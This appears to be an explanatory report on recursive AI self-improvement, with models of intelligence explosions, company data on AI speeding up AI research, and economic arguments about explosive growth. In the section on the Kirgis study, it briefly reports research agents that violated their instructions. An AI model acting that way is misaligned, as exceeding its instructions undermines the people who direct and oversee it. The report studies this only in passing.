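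Bradbury's objection to Aschenbrenner, that automated researchers would lack the computing power to test their ideas, also applies to Jones's model. In Ord's derivation, computing power runs the AI researchers, but they need none for experiments. Ho and Whitfill made experimental compute a separate input and estimated the returns from OpenAI's spending and staff numbers since late 2022. By their figures, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff numbers 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language models threefold. They gave computing power a two-thirds weight, based on its share of research spending. Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in the combined inputs, both measured on a logarithmic scale, gives returns of about 0.96.

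A software explosion would have to happen with little extra computing power, so only the labour input would grow quickly. If labour has one-third of the weight, the returns must be divided by three before they are compared with the threshold, which leaves about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill had also estimated returns for language models by counting papers, which gave a 90 per cent range entirely above 1. After the same adjustment, all their central estimates were below 1.

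The adjustment assumes that labour can replace experiments to a moderate degree. If every discovery needs a minimum amount of experimental compute, an explosion is less likely. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard economic formula in which extra labour becomes less and less useful when computing power is scarce. With one setting of the formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit rules out a singularity, but a decade of progress would still take only four months.

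On the other hand, better researchers might design experiments so well that they need fewer of them. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* considers both possibilities and describes the existing evidence as weak. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, because relying on small runs would ease the computing bottleneck. Such tests would probably help more than further analysis of existing data, but only organisations with enormous computing resources could run them at full scale.

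### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, all growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result depends on the choice of equation. Under dA/dt = A log A, the form Kurzweil preferred, A grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at all times.

To tell the two kinds of growth apart, mathematicians can add up the time A takes to pass through each level on its way to infinity. Each small gain takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed of progress at that level. If the total time is finite, there is a singularity. When the speed is A log A, successive doublings take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a unit of time, and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so there is no singularity. When the speed is A raised to any power above 1, the total is finite.

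Although A log A looks like a very special case, Ord thinks it could arise naturally if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers grew. He concedes that a little crowding could easily prevent this. His stronger reason for expecting growth without a singularity is that AI systems take time to produce their successors.

### The time around the loop

The equations so far assume that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new model before that model can help with research. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time.

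If every generation takes the same amount of time, there can be no singularity, however large the gains become. Suppose each generation takes six months. One generation doubles A, the next quadruples it, and the following two multiply it by 16 and then 256. The average doubling time falls from six months to three, then to a month and a half, then to about three weeks. But only 20 generations fit into ten years, and each multiplies A by a finite amount, so A is still finite at the end.

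A singularity becomes possible if the generations get shorter. In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the research that doubles computer speeds. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes only one, because the AIs then run twice as fast, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to four years, by which time computing speed would be infinite.

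The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if computer speeds do not double with each generation. It is finite if the tenth generation of machines is 100 times as fast as the first and the hundredth is 10,000 times as fast, but not if they are only 10 and 100 times as fast. Neither model is a realistic forecast, because each improvement in chips has required more researchers and more money, and a factory cannot start making a new kind of chip within hours.

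Ord generalises these results in a theorem. A singularity occurs if, and only if, two conditions hold:

1. The generation times shrink quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.
2. The gains from all the generations add up to more than any finite amount.

| Time that each generation takes | Gain from each generation | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 months | Multiplies A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on | No |
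| 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on | Any finite gain, however large | No |
| 2 years, then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | Adds 1 each time | Yes, after 4 years |
| 2 years, then 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on | Adds 1, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on | No, because A never rises by more than 2 |

Larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, but constant gains are enough if the times shrink quickly. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could reduce generation times almost to zero. An agent can already rewrite the supporting software around a model in seconds, but he expects this loop to run out of improvements soon if the model stays the same. Designing a better training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades.

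The theorem is a good reason to reject forecasts of literal infinity, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field makes them. In practice, it matters more how short the generations could become and how much each would add. If a company produced a far better AI system every week, outsiders would see something much like Good's explosion, even though the mathematical condition for a singularity would not hold.

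### The phases Ord expects

The three-month limit in the earlier example applied to doubling time, so it capped the growth rate and prevented growth from staying faster than exponential. Ord's limit applies to generation time and does not restrict how much A gains in each generation. Once generations stop getting shorter, A grows linearly if each one adds a fixed amount, exponentially if each adds a fixed percentage, and faster than exponentially if the percentages keep rising.

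Ord finds a fixed percentage quite plausible, and on that assumption he describes several phases an explosion might go through. Human researchers first produce ordinary exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall towards machine speed and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much faster rate. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

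For example, suppose each generation improves A by 50 per cent and takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting at six months. If no generation can take less than one month, the system reaches that limit after 18 generations and just over four years, when A is about 1,500 times its starting level. A then grows 130-fold a year until it nears the ceiling.

The ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence itself. The systems might run short of training data, or reach the best performance that neural networks or silicon chips allow. Ord warns against assuming that an explosion would end with a perfect reasoner.

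### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Some measures of AI capability could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. One is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If a system makes mistakes in 10 per cent of its tasks, then 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent, this average keeps rising, and it becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes. Measured by reliability, the same system has only gone from 90 per cent to 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the apparent singularity at the edge of a black hole, which physicists eventually traced to their choice of coordinates.

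He thinks METR's time horizon behaves similarly. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need to do it, that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work tested, but the system could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

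The choice of scale matters less when both measures can rise without limit. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm does too, and Bostrom's model would still end in a singularity after 18 months if he measured intelligence logarithmically. Super-exponential growth depends more on the scale, because A can grow faster than every exponential while its logarithm does not.

### Predicting an explosion from early data

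Suppose that AI capability, A, grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after that. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A is finite on every future date. If growth instead follows the equation dA/dt = kA^r, the rising growth rate implies that r is greater than 1, and A becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity. Even three years of data could not distinguish the two cases. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how progress responds to capability at every level, including levels that no system has reached.

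For the same reason, an estimate of the returns to research describes only the period it comes from. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 are some evidence against, but either could change as software improves. Jones designed his equation for an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but an explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation has no hard limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so a sudden, unlimited supply of them would produce unlimited progress at once. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

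Ord warns that self-improvement could be dangerously fast even without a singularity, if it produced only a constant tenfold speed-up. He suggests that policymakers could require leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

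## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Company reports and tests from 2026 give researchers rough numbers for mathematical models of self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used these numbers in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to examine whether AI was already helping AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or chips. They concluded that it probably was not, but that the feedback was getting stronger.

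### The loop and its threshold

Their model is a loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model contributes to further research. The strength of each step is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one per cent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if

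returns to research × gain in research effort from capability × gain in capability from efficiency > 1

"Research effort" combines the work of people and AI systems with the experiments they run. The returns to research already account for ideas getting harder to find. If the product is above 1, each round of improvements adds more research effort than the next round needs, so the growth rate rises. If it is below 1, growth slows unless the company keeps adding staff or chips.

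Cunningham and colleagues estimated the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, staff and computing power had each roughly tripled every year. Ho and Whitfill calculated a similar figure, 0.96, but Whitfill worked on both papers and the papers used similar data.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Doubling a model's training compute tends to raise its score by about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. Their equation defines capability as the exponential of the index, so a gain of 4.5 points per doubling corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5.

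With returns of 1, research effort has to double whenever efficiency doubles, or the next doubling will take longer. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points to the index, so research effort must grow by about 15 per cent per point (the natural log of 2 divided by 4.5), or nearer 17 per cent if the gains compound. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

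The actual gain per point is the least certain part of the calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. About a year later, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI multiplied their output by four. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

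### How much the estimate could change

Even 9 per cent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated the effect, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be 2 to 4 per cent per point. Speeding up people's work also raises total research effort by less than the speedup itself, because research needs experiments as well. The fourfold estimate was also for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it does not quite match the 16-point gap.

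But an average over more than a year can hide a recent surge. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, the gain would have been 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. The authors expect the gain per point to keep rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold is also uncertain because the cited estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. They differ partly because some cover only the initial training run, while others cover every method of improving a model. The table shows the threshold for each estimate, assuming research effort still triples every year.

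| Efficiency growth per year | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Initial training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All methods | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All methods | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the estimated gain of 9 per cent meets the threshold, which reverses the paper's conclusion. But research effort may also have been growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this made total effort grow much faster, the returns to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

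The paper describes another way to estimate the gain per point. Older data on language models suggest that one extra point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems gives the gain in total effort. If that share were 20 per cent, each point would add only 3 to 6 per cent. The share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach the threshold. Companies have published almost nothing about this share, although it should be easy for them to calculate.

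Better algorithms may depend on bigger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that much of the past improvement in algorithms helped mainly at large scale. If that remained true, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover excellent algorithms and gain little from them. However, researchers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected more chips every year, and they might look for different ones if the supply stopped growing.

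### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains some of the most detailed figures from inside an AI company. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

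The share of code written by AI is an even poorer guide to the speed of research. If an engineer spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and AI eliminates that time, the same work still takes 60 per cent of a week, a speed-up of less than 1.7 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it.

The fourfold estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, who estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, and METR has found that software developers can overestimate it.

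Tests with a fixed goal show faster progress. In one, a model must speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and its Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so it does not mean Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster.

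Deciding what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its Claude models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues cite this result as evidence for acceleration, but Anthropic had chosen moments when people did badly. At 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The first set is still useful for comparing models, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51 per cent on it.

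Anthropic also gave agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

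In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic introduced an index of research automation. It reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The index measures how much work people have handed over to Claude, which could increase without producing research results any sooner.

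OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

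Those figures measure how much OpenAI uses its agents, not how much the agents achieve. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power, so the increase cannot be credited entirely to agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than these numbers suggest.

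### Tests on real research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could answer research questions without a score to optimise. They took the questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The agents used general-purpose software, and the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers.

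Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both papers. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues also found recurring problems, including agents that violated their instructions. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may be especially demanding about their own questions. Still, the result is consistent with the company data. Agents are much better at carrying out research than at producing finished work that experts accept.

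METR has tested whether AI agents given more money to spend can further speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors' labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. According to Cunningham and colleagues, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on people continued to produce improvements. The agents' results come from a single run, so the exact level at which they stopped improving is uncertain.

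The author Ramez Naam was also sceptical. In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he interpreted performance on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. In OpenAI's own analysis of everyday use, however, agents' success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. An AI model made these assessments, which cover only tasks with a clear outcome and so probably leave out much of the research that is hardest to automate.

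### When experiments run short

Bradbury argued against Aschenbrenner that automated researchers would run short of computing power for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If it is above 1, the inputs can largely replace each other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits total output.

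The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows but experimental compute does not, assuming the two start out equally important. Research effort starts at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

An elasticity of 0.5 means that an infinite number of automated researchers would only double research effort. The loop could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find so quickly that human researchers would have caused an explosion on their own. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find this fairly implausible.

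Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees from the choices of the AI developers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, based on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

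They then considered that experiments have to get bigger as models do, since a test that was informative for GPT-2 might reveal little about GPT-4. When they counted experiments near the size of the latest models instead of measuring raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The cost of raw computing had fallen, but the cost of an experiment at the frontier had risen faster than wages.

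Neither estimate is reliable. The companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of what they used for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate most, because it implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

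The higher estimate also depends on the method and data used. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently, and to 1.49, with a large margin of error, when they used only data from 2020 onwards. They describe these results as qualitatively similar. But whether labour alone can sustain an explosion depends on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, and neither figure is clearly different from 1. Both researchers also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings "inconclusive".

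An episode at OpenAI suggests that computing power for experiments is scarce in practice. In August 2026, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing power allocated to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers quickly put the chips to other uses, and increased allocations to other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. The company therefore seems to have been short of chips more than ideas. These figures do not show how valuable the replacement experiments were, or whether better planning could have made some of them unnecessary.

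### More capable or more numerous

Unlimited copies of GPT-2 would probably not replace a good researcher, but models that treat AI labour as a single quantity imply that they could. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) avoids this implication by dividing research into many tasks. Capability determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency determines how much of that work a given number of chips can do.

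A self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Tadepalli's estimate of how well some tasks can make up for others implies that a company whose AI could do half the tasks could get at most about six times the output of its human researchers, however many copies of the AI it ran. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

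Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons and takes efficiency growth from earlier studies. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceeded the threshold of 1 in 49 per cent of simulations.

The 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model leaves out shortages of experimental and training compute, which could only make an explosion less likely. It also assumes that capability and efficiency will keep responding to research as they have so far. The simulations are more useful for showing why efficiency growth should be measured. None of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would resolve 45 per cent of the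 uncertainty, more than knowing all the other inputs. The rate could also reverse the Cunningham result, so better data on it from the companies would help to settle both estimates.

### Capability scores over time

If AI were substantially speeding up its own development, its capabilities should be improving at an increasing rate. The Epoch Capabilities Index does not clearly show this. Growth in the best score sped up in 2024 but has since been fairly steady at about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, or about 16 points a year.

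Ordinary growth in efficiency and computing power could explain all of this. Cunningham and colleagues put growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at threefold. Together, these should add 16 to 18 points a year to the index, slightly more than the long-run trend. This estimate is rough because the compute figures for recent models are uncertain. AI could also be contributing a good deal of the efficiency growth while the remaining problems get harder. But so far, the heavy use of agents in research has not produced an obvious acceleration in the index.

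METR's time horizons measure the length of task at which models succeed half the time. Anthropic reports that this length had been doubling every seven months and now doubles roughly every four. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks two years later. The faster trend could be a sign of self-improvement, but companies were also spending far more and training their models on work similar to the tasks measured.

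METR could not follow the trend much further. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so measuring it requires enough tasks that the model fails. Mythos Preview did so well on the longest tasks that METR could say only that its horizon was "at least" 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours could get much the same score as one with a horizon of 60.

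New tasks are expensive because METR must first time skilled people doing them. Timing five people on a 100-hour task takes about three months of full-time skilled work, and the task may be too easy for new models by the time the results are ready. Stanford HAI (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where tests that should have stayed difficult for years reached their limits within months. The time horizon therefore became uninformative just as companies were reporting the largest gains from AI in their own research. Outsiders could track Ord's generation time instead, but only if companies disclosed it.

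### Narrow and broad acceleration

AI research could accelerate without a similar change elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Narrow capabilities are enough for the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. AI might therefore improve faster at programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check easily, while improving at its old pace in messier jobs. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

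A narrow acceleration may also be short. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". During one, every measurement of the loop could be above the threshold, with little sign that the acceleration was about to end.

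But narrow progress could also spread. A system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help with work that is hard to turn into a test. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that are easy to score, so a capability index could rise quickly whether or not the progress spread. To find out whether it had, researchers would also have to measure how well AI does in ordinary workplaces, where people often disagree about what counts as success.

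## Whether economic growth could explode

An economic singularity, in the accelerating-change sense of the word, would be a sharp and continuing acceleration in the growth of the whole economy, beyond the 2 or 3 per cent a year that rich countries are used to. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use a milder, measurable definition. They call growth explosive if gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, exceeds its previous peak by more than 30 per cent. Comparing it with the peak excludes rebounds from disasters. Steady growth at such a rate would never make output infinite, so explosive growth in this sense need not be a finite-time singularity.

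Annual percentages make these predictions sound smaller than they are. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the annual growth rate that implies.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
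| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 32,768 times |

Moll and Imas collected predictions from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Aschenbrenner wrote of 30 per cent or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, but two doublings in a decade would need only about 15 per cent a year.

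Self-reinforcing AI progress inside laboratories could leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged for years. Economic growth could also explode without such progress. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, technology stays fixed, and growth explodes because people keep building more AI workers.

### Growth has sped up before

The historical case begins with the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who compared population size with population growth back to a million BC. For most of that time, larger populations grew faster. Kremer explained this by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, better technology produced more food, and more food supported more people. He also looked at regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By the time Europeans reached them, the larger regions had more advanced technology, as the theory predicts.

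New ideas once made people richer, and the extra wealth supported a larger population, which produced more ideas. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children, although ideas still made people richer. Erdil and Besiroglu think this explains why growth in world output stopped accelerating in the twentieth century.

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) described the same history as three stages, hunting, farming and industry, with the world economy growing roughly a hundred times faster in each than in the one before. Another speedup of that size would give an economy that doubles in days or weeks. This extrapolates from two transitions, and Hanson himself called it only a weak suggestion.

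David Roodman (2020) fitted a single equation with random shocks to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years. In the median projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that such a growth process is unstable, not as a literal forecast. The equation also overpredicts growth in recent decades, as one would expect if the feedback loop between output and population had broken. Estimates of output in the distant past are partly guesswork, and Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge reasonable debate about how well such models fit them.

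History therefore gives little reason to expect a singularity in 2047. But growth accelerated in the past when extra output could produce extra workers, which suggests a condition for a singularity that AI could restore.

### Workers that output can buy

A company can use its profits to buy more machines, but not to increase the adult population. If AI could do any job, companies could accumulate labour just as they accumulate capital.

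Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument is that such an economy would have increasing returns. Suppose it doubles its machines, its AI workers and its research effort. If twice the inputs produce twice the goods, output doubles even with no new ideas. The extra research also raises productivity. Using data from Bloom and his co-authors, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the returns to research for the whole US economy are about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 per cent. Output therefore rises about 2.5-fold. The economy can invest the surplus in more machines and AI workers, so the next doubling comes sooner.

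An explosion inside a laboratory with a fixed number of chips would require returns above 1, so returns of 0.32 would be far too low. The threshold is lower for the whole economy because output can pay for more chips. At 0.32, growth in this model would still accelerate even if doubling the inputs raised output by only slightly more than 60 per cent before counting new ideas.

Their other main argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that hardware with the computing power of a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI software used that hardware as efficiently as a brain does, and each system produced as much as an average American worker, it would pay for itself very quickly. They calculate that an economy would then grow by over 30 per cent a year if it saved at least a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. A delay of a few years between investing and getting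 the AI workers makes little difference to the result.

The $15,000 is the most doubtful number in this calculation. It covers only computation, and doing the work of a nurse or an electrician would also require a robot, which would add to the cost. Saving might also fall short. Hanson's 1998 essay *Is a singularity just around the corner?* points out that people demand higher returns before they will save a larger share of their income, while each extra project an economy funds tends to be worse than the last. This is a strong objection to forecasts that depend on exceptional saving, but it is weaker here because a fifth of output is not an exceptional amount to save.

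Erdil and Besiroglu also reviewed nine counterarguments, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods made by other people. They took regulation seriously but thought it would need lasting cooperation among many countries. They complained that those who cite physical limits seldom calculate how much growth the limits would allow. The complaint is fair, although limits that nobody has calculated could still constrain growth. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". Tom Davidson had earlier given 30 per cent, assuming that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive. Both estimates rely on models that economists have tested only on economies growing by a few per cent a year, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against placing much confidence in their own estimate.

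### One job that nobody can automate

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2018) showed that full automation could make economic growth explode, but that it would take little to prevent this. Suppose machines make everything, including more machines. If each dollar of machinery produces 30 cents of output a year and owners reinvest a fifth of that, the stock of machinery grows by 6 per cent a year before wear and tear. If technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 12 per cent a year. Steady technological progress therefore keeps raising the growth rate, though output stays finite on every date. If machines also do the research, more machines speed up technological progress, which leads to still more machines, and output can become infinite within a finite time.

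Growth might not explode if some essential task still needs people. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that spending tends to shift towards the work that is hardest to improve. If a restaurant had free ingredients and instant cooking, it would still have to pay its waiters, and their wages would make up nearly all of its costs.

The table shows how far output could rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited quantities and people did the rest no better than before. The figures use an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so more of one task can only partly make up for a shortage of another.

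| Share of costs that AI takes over | Maximum output if displaced workers stay idle | Maximum output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

A task that makes up 1 per cent of costs is therefore enough to rule out infinite output, but it would still allow a very long boom. A twentyfold increase in output over 25 years is growth of nearly 13 per cent a year, so someone who accepts the Baumol argument can still believe the milder forecasts from AI companies. The argument is a much stronger objection to claims about the next few years, when AI will do a smaller share of the work.

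In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) develops the same idea under the name "weak links". US output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet arrived. Jones expects the jobs that AI cannot yet do to hold growth back at first, possibly for decades. If AI eventually automates almost all of them, he thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year. After finishing the paper, Jones took leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

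### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) asked how to tell whether an economic singularity is approaching. Like Aghion, Jones and Jones, he thought the answer depended on substitution, in his case how easily information can replace everything else. It cannot replace food, for example, but if it can increasingly replace labour, energy and materials, its rapid progress spreads to the whole economy. Otherwise, that progress eventually stops mattering.

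Nordhaus looked for signs of explosive growth in US data. On the production side, productivity growth would accelerate, owners of capital would receive a growing share of income, and information technology would make up a growing share of capital. On the consumer side, people would spend a growing share of their money on the industries whose productivity is rising fastest.

The hypothesis failed its most direct test, because productivity growth had not accelerated. Spending had not clearly shifted towards the fast-improving industries either. The shares going to capital and information technology had both risen, as the hypothesis predicts, but so slowly that a singularity would be many decades away on those trends. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was "not near", and he kept that conclusion in the version he published in 2021.

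Both versions came out before ChatGPT, so they don't cover generative AI. The tests may also give little warning. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth can stay ordinary while almost everything is automated, then accelerate sharply when machines take over the last essential tasks. If the economy keeps failing Nordhaus's tests, that is good evidence that no explosion has begun, but weaker evidence about what would follow full automation.

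### Quiggin and the price of computation

The economist John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion ten years before Nordhaus, with a simpler test. In *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book, he accepted that computers might become a thousand times better in twenty years and asked what people would do with them. They might do much the same things as before at almost no cost. Computing would then contribute less and less to growth, and the rest of the economy would continue as usual. Alternatively, digital technology might take over one industry after another, as it had with photography and music, and those industries would then improve as fast as computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where he estimated technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades and 70 per cent a year from about 1990.

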